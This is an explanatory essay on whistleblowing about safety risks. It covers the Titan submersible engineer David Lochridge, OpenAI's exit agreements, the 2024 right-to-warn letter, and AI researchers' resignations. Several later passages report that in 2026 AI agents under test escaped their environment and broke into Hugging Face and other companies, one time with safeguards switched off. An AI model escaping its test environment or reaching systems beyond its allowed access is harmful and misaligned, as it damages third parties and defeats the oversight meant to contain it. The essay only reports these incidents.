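- The grooves for the rubber seals on both domes departed from standard design, and each had an extra hole that could let in water.
- The engineering director had refused to give him the pressure-test records for the viewport, the acrylic window at the front.
- The cabin floor was made of a plastic that kept burning after he took the flame away, and gave off toxic fumes.
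- Two of four bolts were missing from a support.
- He had no access that day to the oxygen system, the cabin batteries or the control computers.

He had shown that nobody at OceanGate had enough evidence to know whether the hull was defective, and he proposed a way to gather that evidence.

### Rush's answer

Rush called a meeting the next day, which lasted two hours according to BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. In the transcript published by the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush argued that a scan was pointless because no available method could examine five-inch-thick carbon fiber on that scale. He said a scan might find a large delamination but not the small ones. He also dismissed the cut-off ends as evidence, comparing their use to "judging a GM plant by what's in the dumpster."

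Rush relied on acoustic monitoring. Sensors on the hull would pick up the sounds of fibers breaking and layers separating, and he said this "will tell me way before it fails." He cited a test of a one-third-scale model that had failed at 6,500 psi. He said the team had known at 4,500 psi that the model would fail, and that the real hull was thicker for its size and better made.

Seawater pressure reaches 4,500 psi at about 3,100 meters and 6,500 psi at about 4,450 meters. The *Titanic* lies at about 3,800 meters. A pilot who heard the warning and turned back at once would have had some room to spare, so Rush's plan was not absurd. But raising the pressure until a model breaks shows little about a hull that has already made dozens of dives, and Lochridge had written about fatigue over many dives. The plan also required someone to interpret the sounds correctly and be willing to cancel a dive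 because of them.

The two men also disagreed about who was entitled to decide. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes Rush telling Lochridge that "there has to be some confidence in senior management" and that not everybody at Boeing signs off on the aerodynamics. Rush said he did not want to pressure Lochridge into approving a dive that might kill him, and that he understood the risk he was taking. He could accept that risk for himself in a test dive, but the customers who would dive later had not read the inspection report.

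OceanGate gave its account of the dismissal in the lawsuit, which is among the papers released as OSHA (2018). The company said that Lochridge was not an engineer and had repeatedly refused to believe its lead engineer, who considered acoustic monitoring and gradually deeper test dives better than a scan. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge after he said, when asked, that he could not accept its plans and would not authorize any crewed tests without a scan. Both sides agree on the main facts, but OceanGate treated his refusal as a reason to fire him, while he regarded the firing as punishment for a safety warning.

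OceanGate also claimed that he had wanted to lose his job. He had become a permanent US resident four weeks earlier, on December 22, 2017, and the company had paid his legal fees. He also returned his laptop with the drive wiped. The timing fits OceanGate's claim, but he kept pressing the same technical concerns with a federal agency long after he had anything to gain from being dismissed.

### Ten months at OSHA

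On February 6, Lochridge emailed OSHA's whistleblower office in Seattle, attaching his inspection report and his dismissal letter. He wrote that the viewport was one of his main concerns and that its manufacturer had certified it only to 1,000 meters. DIVE Magazine's *Safety record of Titanic sub called into question* (2023) gives the viewport's rating as 1,300 meters, while Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* gives it as 2,130 feet, or about 650 meters. All three figures are far short of the depth of the Titanic wreck.

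Lochridge's complaint to OSHA alleged retaliatory dismissal rather than a problem with *Titan*'s safety, and OSHA first had to find a statute that covered him. The investigator settled on the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects seamen who report maritime safety problems to the Coast Guard or another federal agency. The act applies to people who work on US-flagged vessels or vessels owned by US citizens. When the investigator asked on February 23 whether he qualified, Lochridge replied within half an hour, listing his work on US-owned support vessels. OSHA opened the case three days later. *Titan*'s planned Bahamian ownership might have complicated the case. OceanGate maintained that the claim was invalid.

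On March 7 the investigator told Lochridge that OSHA had notified the Coast Guard of his complaint. The notice may have been an email of February 26, whose addressee is redacted. The sender enclosed a copy of the retaliation complaint, mentioned OSHA's investigation and offered further help, but did not mention the hull or the viewport or ask anyone to inspect them. A Coast Guard officer who received the email could easily have thought it was about an employment dispute that another agency was handling. OSHA's later emails to Lochridge, about delays and settlement terms, did not mention any response from the Coast Guard.

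Lochridge asked for news on August 29, almost seven months after he had complained, and raised the viewport issue again. The investigator replied that he had "not started actively investigating" because he was still finishing several older complaints. That explanation is believable. OSHA had already interviewed Lochridge, obtained OceanGate's response and collected a recording of the January meeting, which Lochridge said was missing 15 to 18 minutes. In October the investigator asked for a transcript, calling the recording crucial. A Labor Department lawyer had expressed some doubt about Lochridge's case in March, writing that the facts alleged by the company "do give me some pause."

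| Stage | Dates in 2018 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report to dismissal | January 18 to 19 | 1 day |
| Dismissal to OSHA complaint | January 19 to February 6 | 18 days |
| Complaint to word that the Coast Guard knew | February 6 to March 7 | 29 days |
| Threat of a lawsuit to delivery of the court papers | March 16 to June 30 | 106 days |
| Court papers to settlement | June 30 to November 24 | 147 days |
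| Settlement to closure of the OSHA case | November 24 to December 13 | 19 days |
| Whole OSHA case | February 6 to December 13 | 310 days |

### The lawsuit and the settlement

OceanGate moved faster than OSHA, and on March 16 its lawyer sent Lochridge a draft lawsuit against him and his wife. It accused him of fraud, misappropriating trade secrets and breaking an agreement he had signed in 2016, with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. OceanGate listed his discussion of confidential information with OSHA among the alleged breaches. This claim was weak if he counted as a seaman, since no contract can waive a seaman's rights under the Act, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Seaman's Protection Act (SPA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*.

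The OSHA investigator recognized the draft lawsuit as a SLAPP suit, one meant to silence a critic by making him pay for a defense. He and his supervisor planned to add the threatened lawsuit to the complaint as further retaliation. In August, Lochridge was still asking when OSHA would write to OceanGate about it.

The company wanted at least $23,767, the sum of his immigration fees and a $7,500 relocation payment. He worried more about the cost of defending himself. In April he told OSHA that OceanGate was threatening to accuse him of immigration fraud and to contact a former employer and his ex-wife. He said the company would stop only if he paid, dropped his complaint and destroyed every copy of his inspection report. This is his account, though he wrote it at the time. His lawyer expected to win in court, but he and his wife could not keep paying legal fees. The investigator recommended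 mediation and told him that having a lawyer put him "on an equal footing with OceanGate."

OceanGate also accused him of being behind letters from others in the submersible industry, which he denied. Engineers connected with the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, had prepared a letter to the company dated March 27. They warned of outcomes "from minor to catastrophic", according to Heavy's *David Lochridge*, which quotes the letter secondhand. Lochridge had told OSHA in February that three industry experts who had not seen his report shared his concerns. The letter therefore added little about *Titan*'s specific defects, but it showed that specialists with no employment dispute also thought OceanGate was taking serious risks.

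Lochridge filed a counterclaim for wrongful termination in August after receiving the court papers, Business Insider reported. The counterclaim put his objections to the untested hull in a public court file, where reporters found them when *Titan* went missing in 2023. The Seaman's Protection Act would also have let him take his retaliation claim to federal court from early September, 210 days after his OSHA complaint, but that would have meant more legal fees.

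The two sides settled in November on terms they did not disclose, according to The Daily Herald's *Former OceanGate employee raised safety issues about missing submersible*. OceanGate dropped its lawsuit and Lochridge withdrew his OSHA complaint. OSHA, which has to approve such settlements, insisted on an addendum stating that the agreement would not prevent him from testifying truthfully in a government investigation. It closed the case on December 13 without deciding whether OceanGate had retaliated against him. Lochridge testified before the Marine Board in September 2024.

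### Was it the failure he had warned about?

The Board found that *Titan*'s carbon-fiber hull had lost its structural integrity. According to gCaptain, it concluded that the failure probably started in either the adhesive joint between the forward dome and its titanium segment or the carbon fiber near the forward end. Lochridge had asked OceanGate to test the hull and the glue at both ends, though the glue he described joined the titanium segments to the carbon fiber rather than to the domes.

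The match is close, but OceanGate later replaced the hull he had inspected, so the voids he saw in the cut-off pieces cannot have caused the implosion. His general warning still applied to the new hull. He had said that repeated dives could damage carbon fiber from the inside and that OceanGate should not put people in a hull without examining it. Neither the viewport, which he had stressed most in his emails to OSHA, nor the seal grooves were among the Board's two probable starting points for the implosion.

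NTSB (2025) also criticized OceanGate's "flawed analysis" of its acoustic and strain data, which Rush had preferred to a scan as a measure of the hull's condition. The sensors may have been able to give enough warning, as Rush believed, but OceanGate could not interpret their data reliably. According to Hawkinson, in *Titan sub disaster report latest*, the Board found that the company kept using *Titan* after a series of incidents had compromised the hull.

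The Board called the deaths preventable. It identified eight primary causes and four contributing ones, and criticized OceanGate for intimidating employees, including through its lawsuit against Lochridge, according to DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025). The Board wrote that company officials had met his recommendations with "strong resistance and disdain", as quoted in OGV Energy's *OceanGate Titan submersible*. Rush died before the Board published its findings. A spokesperson said the company had wound down its operations and cooperated with the investigation, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*.

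### Could the agencies have stopped the dives?

Lochridge testified that the disaster could have been prevented if OSHA had investigated his complaint, Manila Bulletin's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented* (2024) reported. The Board partly agreed, criticizing the lack of a timely OSHA investigation and the poor coordination between OSHA and the Coast Guard. Proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon the *Titanic* dives, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*.

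It is uncertain whether regulators could have stopped the dives. An OSHA ruling for Lochridge in the summer of 2018 could have given him back his job, but it could not have grounded *Titan*. The Coast Guard was better placed to act, although its authority over a foreign-owned vessel in international waters would have been open to dispute. Still, OceanGate was assembling *Titan* in Washington State, where an inspector could have asked for the viewport's certificate and compared its rated depth with the depth of the *Titanic*, without any expertise in carbon fiber. The rating was a good reason to halt the dives, whether or not the viewport was the part that eventually failed.

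Lochridge asked for the viewport's test records, and the engineering director refused. A classification society would have routinely asked for the same records. OceanGate could refuse its own employee without consequence, but if the law had required certification, refusing a society would have left the company without a certificate it needed to operate. Because the law did not require one, the main obstacle to a crewed dive in January 2018 was Lochridge's signature, and Rush removed that obstacle in a day. All three of the company's engineering directors told the Board that Rush made the engineering decisions himself.

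OceanGate reasonably objected that classification rules written for metal hulls did not suit its design, and a company building something new may have to work ahead of the rules. But an outside engineer can judge test results even where no rule exists, and OceanGate left that judgment to the person who most wanted to dive. The lack of rules also weakened Lochridge's position. He could not point to a standard for carbon-fiber hulls that OceanGate had broken, so his warning reached the government as a dispute about his job. Employees of AI developers have the same difficulty pointing to a broken standard.

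According to gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul*, the Board recommended requiring submersibles to meet the standards of a recognized outside organization, as ships do. It also proposed a written agreement between OSHA and the Coast Guard on each agency's role when a seaman complains. A US requirement might not reach a foreign vessel diving in international waters, where OceanGate had said *Titan* would operate, so the NTSB also called for making existing international guidance on such vessels mandatory.

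## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that permanently forbade them to disparage the company. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. OceanGate had to threaten Lochridge with a lawsuit to pressure him, but OpenAI could pressure former employees without going to court because its contracts gave it control over equity they thought was theirs.

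The agreements became public as several of OpenAI's safety researchers were leaving. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology. Over the following months, some employees also took their complaints to the SEC and Congress.

### What the exit papers required

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, as units in a holding company. Employees earn these units, or "vest" them, over four years. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter vest after the first year and the rest vest monthly. Vox reported that technology workers tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received and do not expect a company to take it back.

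Under OpenAI's contract, a departing employee lost all her units, vested or not, unless she signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is a promise not to sue the company over past events. The clause on releases did not mention non-disparagement, but it required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could add other terms. An employee who read the clause when she joined would have expected to give up her right to sue, but might have learned of any other terms only when she left.

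By 2024 the release had 25 numbered paragraphs, according to a redacted set of exit papers, OpenAI (2024). Several of them affected anyone who might want to give a warning:

- The employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered statements about its officers, directors and equity holders.
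- She had to keep the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If one of them told somebody else, she was liable.
- If OpenAI proved that she had broken either promise, it could take back her equity and recover its legal costs.
- She gave up her existing claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.

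She could still complain to any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. The release mainly restricted what she could tell the public.

Under the disparagement wording, a former employee who accurately described a safety failure could argue that she meant to protect people, not to harm OpenAI's reputation. But she would have to argue this in private arbitration, where the loser normally paid the winner's legal fees, and she could also lose her equity, so few people would take the risk of giving an interview.

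The secrecy clause made the arrangement hard to discover. Vox's first report on the agreements, which Willison quotes, said that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. The clause covered the agreement's terms rather than its existence, but a former employee who explained why she could not comment would have revealed one of the terms. Outsiders could not tell whether a researcher who left quietly had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

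### Seven days to sign

OpenAI's separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned that refusing to sign could affect the employee's equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

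OpenAI could also make the equity worthless by preventing its sale. Its units do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organizes with buyers it has approved. Under OpenAI's 2023 contract, the holding company's manager, another OpenAI company, decided who could take part. After one former employee refused to sign the first release and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units. It wrote instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, which would have left him with no practical way to sell.

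When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say whether they could sell if they had refused to sign.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME, and resigned in the spring of 2024. VentureBeat reported that he had hoped OpenAI would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that he left after concluding it would not. He refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to remain free to criticize the company.

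He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, in a New York Times article that NZ Herald republished. TIME gives approximately $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives nearly $2 million. The units have no exact price because nobody can freely trade them, so estimates can easily differ by this much.

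OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, including those of people who had refused to sign. If it kept that promise, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. But he made his decision before the promise, when, according to OpenAI's own papers, he would lose it.

Despite his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement that he, like other employees, had signed when he joined. He could say publicly that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, but he could not freely disclose the results of an unpublished safety test. This may be one reason his public warnings that spring were so general.

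### The apology and the reversal

Vox published its first article on the agreements on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its exit papers contained a provision for doing so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

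Vox then published documents with the executives' signatures. Altman had signed the holding company's contract as chief executive on April 10, 2023, and Kwon had signed a separation letter as general counsel. Kwon's signature is harder to explain. Altman may not have read the clause, because chief executives sign many long contracts that their lawyers prepare. The letter Kwon signed was short, and it stated in one sentence that employees had to sign a release to keep their units.

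According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew of the company's practices. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the declaration as part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses and would remove them from its standard exit papers, according to CNBC. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed it was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the clauses. Vox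 noted that OpenAI had not promised to let people who refused to sign join tender offers.

Five years passed before anyone in management acted on the problem in the exit papers, and OpenAI reversed course six days after Vox's first article. The company might still have changed the papers without the press coverage, since Kwon said his team had already found the problem.

### Departures from the safety teams

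In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power.

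OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The details that became public in June came from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. He said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier received a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the document and the company's personnel records.

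Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. On May 15, Leike wrote only that he had resigned, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later, on the day of Vox's first article, he explained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved some of its members to other groups. Altman wrote that he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more work to do.

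More researchers left over the summer, including John Schulman, another co-founder. In August, Kokotajlo, by then a former employee, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16, according to Fortune (2024). AGI is a hypothetical AI system that could do most of the work people do. If his estimate is right, losing nearly half of these staff would have reduced OpenAI's capacity for this research, whatever their reasons for leaving.

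### The letter of June 4, 2024

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* twelve days after OpenAI's reversal. Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names, and the other six stayed anonymous.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | None | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
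| Current Google DeepMind employees | Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic | None |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | Ramana Kumar | None |

Nanda was the only signatory to criticize the industry under his own name while still working at one of these companies. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could make up for this. OpenAI had such a structure, in which a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. The board had dismissed Altman in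 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalled that the vast majority of employees then threatened to quit. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. They said that confidentiality agreements prevent employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and that ordinary whistleblower law is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

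The claim about confidentiality agreements is too broad, at least for OpenAI, whose 2024 release allowed former employees to give information to any government agency. This may not have helped them much, since no agency was responsible for deciding whether an AI model was safe to deploy.

The argument about the law is stronger, because the danger an AI researcher reports may not break any rule. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body.

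The letter described no particular incident, product or date. Confidentiality agreements may explain this, and the signatories were asking for a policy change, not reporting a defect. Unlike Lochridge's inspection report on *Titan*, though, the letter gave readers no specific claim to check.

### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit themselves voluntarily to four principles:

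1. **Criticism.** A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks. Nor will it punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits, a description that fits both the cancellation of units and exclusion from tender offers.
2. **Anonymous reporting.** Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" is a demanding condition, because an employee would need some assurance beyond the company's word that it could not identify her.
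3. **Open discussion.** Employees may raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those three recipients, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Publication as a last resort.** A company will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process like the one in the second principle, once their company had an adequate one. Until then, employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

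### Should employees publish confidential information?

A company could accept the first three principles and still have good reasons to reject the fourth. The third principle explicitly protects trade secrets, but the fourth does not, and a description of a dangerous capability could easily reveal how the company had trained the model. An employee who published details of a weak safeguard would also inform people who wanted to misuse the model, perhaps before the company could fix the weakness.

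Individual employees may also not be able to judge these matters well enough. Pierson raised real problems at Renton, but his claims about the cause of the crashes went further than the evidence. An AI researcher who sees one alarming test result may not know that another team has already dealt with it. If she publishes it and turns out to be wrong, that is hard to undo.

The letter's conditions address part of this. An employee would have to avoid unnecessary disclosures, and a company could delay publication by creating an adequate process, which would give it a chance to correct her mistake or fix the safeguard first. Companies would have a reason to make the process work, since they would otherwise have to tolerate publication. These conditions would also have been reasonable in the industrial cases, where workers generally went to their managers or a regulator before talking to the press.

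But the signatories did not define when a process is adequate or when it has failed. Suppose an employee reports a dangerous capability, the board and an independent expert examine it and conclude that the safeguards are sufficient, and she still disagrees. Counting this as a failure would let any employee overrule the experts, but otherwise a company with a compliant board and a friendly expert could keep anything secret. The principle would need a body outside the company with the authority to decide, and none existed in June 2024.

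Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests and teaches at New York University, doubted that large companies would agree to such terms and enforce them. She told TechRepublic that open letters from employees achieve little without public support, and that pressuring boards or withholding investment might work better.

### What OpenAI and the other companies did

Verma and Tiku report in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers* that Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, agreed on the day of the letter that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". In that response, she neither accepted nor rejected any of the letter's principles. Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply to the reporters.

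OpenAI described its policies more fully on July 31 in a reply to five senators, which Senator Warren's office (2024) summarized in a later letter. By then OpenAI had met much of the first principle. It said it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. This sounds broader than its May announcement, which made an exception for mutual agreements.

OpenAI responded to the second principle by pointing to its anonymous "Integrity Line", which it had introduced in March 2024, before the letter. Staff could use it to raise concerns about AI safety or violations of law and policy. This only partly met the principle, because the signatories also wanted the process to reach regulators and an independent organization.

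OpenAI's handbook prohibited retaliation against employees who raised issues and stated that they could report to any government agency. The summary does not mention statements to the public, which the letter's third principle also covers, and it contains nothing resembling the fourth principle.

### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements violated rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency. They needed to show only that OpenAI's contracts discouraged people from reporting violations of securities law, not that its models were dangerous.

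They made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements, which Senator Warren's office quoted. The redacted 2024 release supports some of them better than others.

| Allegation | Text of the 2024 release |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports to the SEC | The clause has no specific exemption, but another paragraph allows employees to give information to any federal agency |
| Employees needed the company's consent to give federal authorities confidential information | Employees needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose proprietary information; the paragraph has no exception for the government |
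| Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential | The release required this, with limited exceptions |
| Employees had to waive rewards meant to encourage reporting | Employees waived monetary recovery from agency proceedings |

OpenAI's best defense is the general permission to talk to agencies, which might override the consent requirement. But a former employee reading the release without a lawyer could not be sure that it does. The waiver of rewards is also ambiguous. One paragraph limits it to money from OpenAI, which would exclude SEC rewards because the SEC pays them itself, but another paragraph has no such limit. The complaint may also have concerned other OpenAI agreements with fewer exceptions.

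The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had already reformed its contracts. They argued that AI companies would otherwise keep signaling to employees that they must honor a "code of silence".

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress wrote to Altman three times that summer. Senators Schatz, Luján, Welch, Warner and King wrote on July 22, and Senator Grassley wrote on August 1 about the non-disclosure agreements. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote on August 8.

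Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened as a result and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document took precedence if the handbook allowed something that an employee's contract prohibited. An anonymous hotline may exist for years without changing a decision, as BP's workers knew, so the number of reports that led to action would have been better evidence of whether the Integrity Line worked than a description of the policy.

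They also said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. This was one of the few public warnings by an OpenAI employee that another company confirmed.

In the same letter, Warren and Trahan mistakenly wrote that a group of employees had announced in an open letter "last month" that they had lost confidence in OpenAI. The right-to-warn letter was two months old by then and does not contain that statement, which resembles Kokotajlo's explanation of his own resignation. The mistake made the 13 signatories' accusations against OpenAI seem more direct than they were.

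Warren and Trahan also observed that OpenAI employees appeared to have raised concerns publicly only after the company released a product. Leike, for example, criticized OpenAI's priorities a few days after it announced GPT-4o. By then, it was too late for a regulator to delay the release, even if one had had the power.

### William Saunders before the Senate

William Saunders, one of the signatories, had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, including on Superalignment. He testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) combines claims about what OpenAI had done with predictions about what AI might do.

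Saunders's most specific claim about past conduct was that, for long periods, security vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not give dates, describe the vulnerabilities or say that anyone had stolen a model. An auditor could check the claim against OpenAI's access settings and its records of known flaws. Saunders had worked at OpenAI, so he was in a good position to know. His account makes it more plausible that Aschenbrenner's memo to the board described a real problem, but it does not show why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner.

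Saunders also said that Superalignment's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI's records of computing use would show whether the team received its promised 20%. Fortune's sources had given the same account in May, but they knew the team's work closely and may have included some of the same people, so they only modestly corroborate his account.

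His claim that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" is partly a judgment, but it could be partly checked by comparing the company's test schedules with its release dates. Warren and Trahan quoted a Washington Post report in which another former employee described the safety work before a product launch as rushed and "not very solid".

Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The absence of such a system by then would not prove him wrong, because he said only that it was plausible. He also warned that AGI could conduct cyberattacks on its own or help people create new biological weapons, and that OpenAI might fail to notice dangerous capabilities in its future models.

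The Hugging Face breach of 2026 showed that an AI system could attack another company's computers without anyone telling it to, which makes his warning about cyberattacks more credible. The breach did not cause the catastrophic harm he feared. The model was being tested for hacking skills at the time, so the breach alone does not show that OpenAI had overlooked the capability.

Saunders asked Congress to require outside testing of AI systems before and after their release, with the results shared. He also asked for a clear point of contact in government for employees and legal protection for those who used it.

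## AI researchers who resigned with public warnings

Saunders took his account of OpenAI to a Senate subcommittee. The AI researchers who resigned with warnings in 2026 wrote for the public instead, in newspapers, magazines and posts on X, and there is no sign that any of them complained to a regulator. Some of their claims concern specific conduct that someone with access to a company's records could check. Others are judgments of a company's culture or forecasts of catastrophe, which are much harder to test.

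### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research team. His work there included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. On February 9, 2026, he announced his resignation on X and posted the letter he had shared with colleagues, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported. He wrote that the world was "in peril" and that AI was only part of "a whole series of interconnected crises".

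Sharma's criticism of Anthropic was mild. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes the whole passage, in which he says he has seen the same thing in himself and in society at large. Reports that left this out made him sound more accusatory than he was.

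Many readers made fun of Sharma's letter, which had footnotes and ended with a poem. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics" and wrote that such resignations are often advertisements for the departing employee or a new startup. Landymore admitted that this explanation did not fit Sharma, who hoped to study poetry. The complaint about specifics is still fair, because Sharma did not identify a decision or a weak safeguard that anyone could investigate.

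Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned two days later in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News, Hitzig wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", including their medical fears, relationship problems and career worries. She thought OpenAI was about to repeat Facebook's mistake. A company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product for longer, so it has a reason to build a chatbot that keeps them talking. Hitzig feared OpenAI would end up influencing users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

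OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that these promises would last, because the company was "building an economic engine" that would push it to break them (Tech Brew, 2026). The promises also cover only part of her concern, since an answer free of advertisers' influence can still encourage a lonely user to come back every evening.

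She was less sure that the harm had begun, writing only that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". But the promises and the product were both public, so outsiders could watch for a breach without her help. If they found one, they could complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

Some departures that the press added to this list came without a warning. Entrepreneur grouped Sharma and Hitzig with two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who left within 24 hours of each other that week, but it quoted no warning from either co-founder. Gizmodo linked Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI to the company's Pentagon deal. She also wrote that she was proud of what she and her colleagues had built.

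### Did anyone warn of the summer incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests.

The two companies were fairly specific about what had gone wrong. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic said a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An employee who had noticed either problem could have explained it to a regulator in a sentence or two.

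No employee seems to have warned the public before the incidents. Sharma and Hitzig had written about other subjects, and the better-known resignations came afterward. Lau and colleagues mention no earlier warning from an employee. Someone may have objected internally, or told an agency in confidence, without the public learning of it.

Saunders came closest to warning that a model could escape during testing. He warned the Senate in 2024 about cyberattacks by AI, but he did not mention escape.

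Anyone at Anthropic would have found it difficult to give a specific warning if the people running the tests believed the environment was closed. OpenAI's case is different because somebody decided to leave the safeguards off, and some employees must have known, though they may have thought the test environment would hold. The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public notice when it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

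### "Pacing the Frontier"

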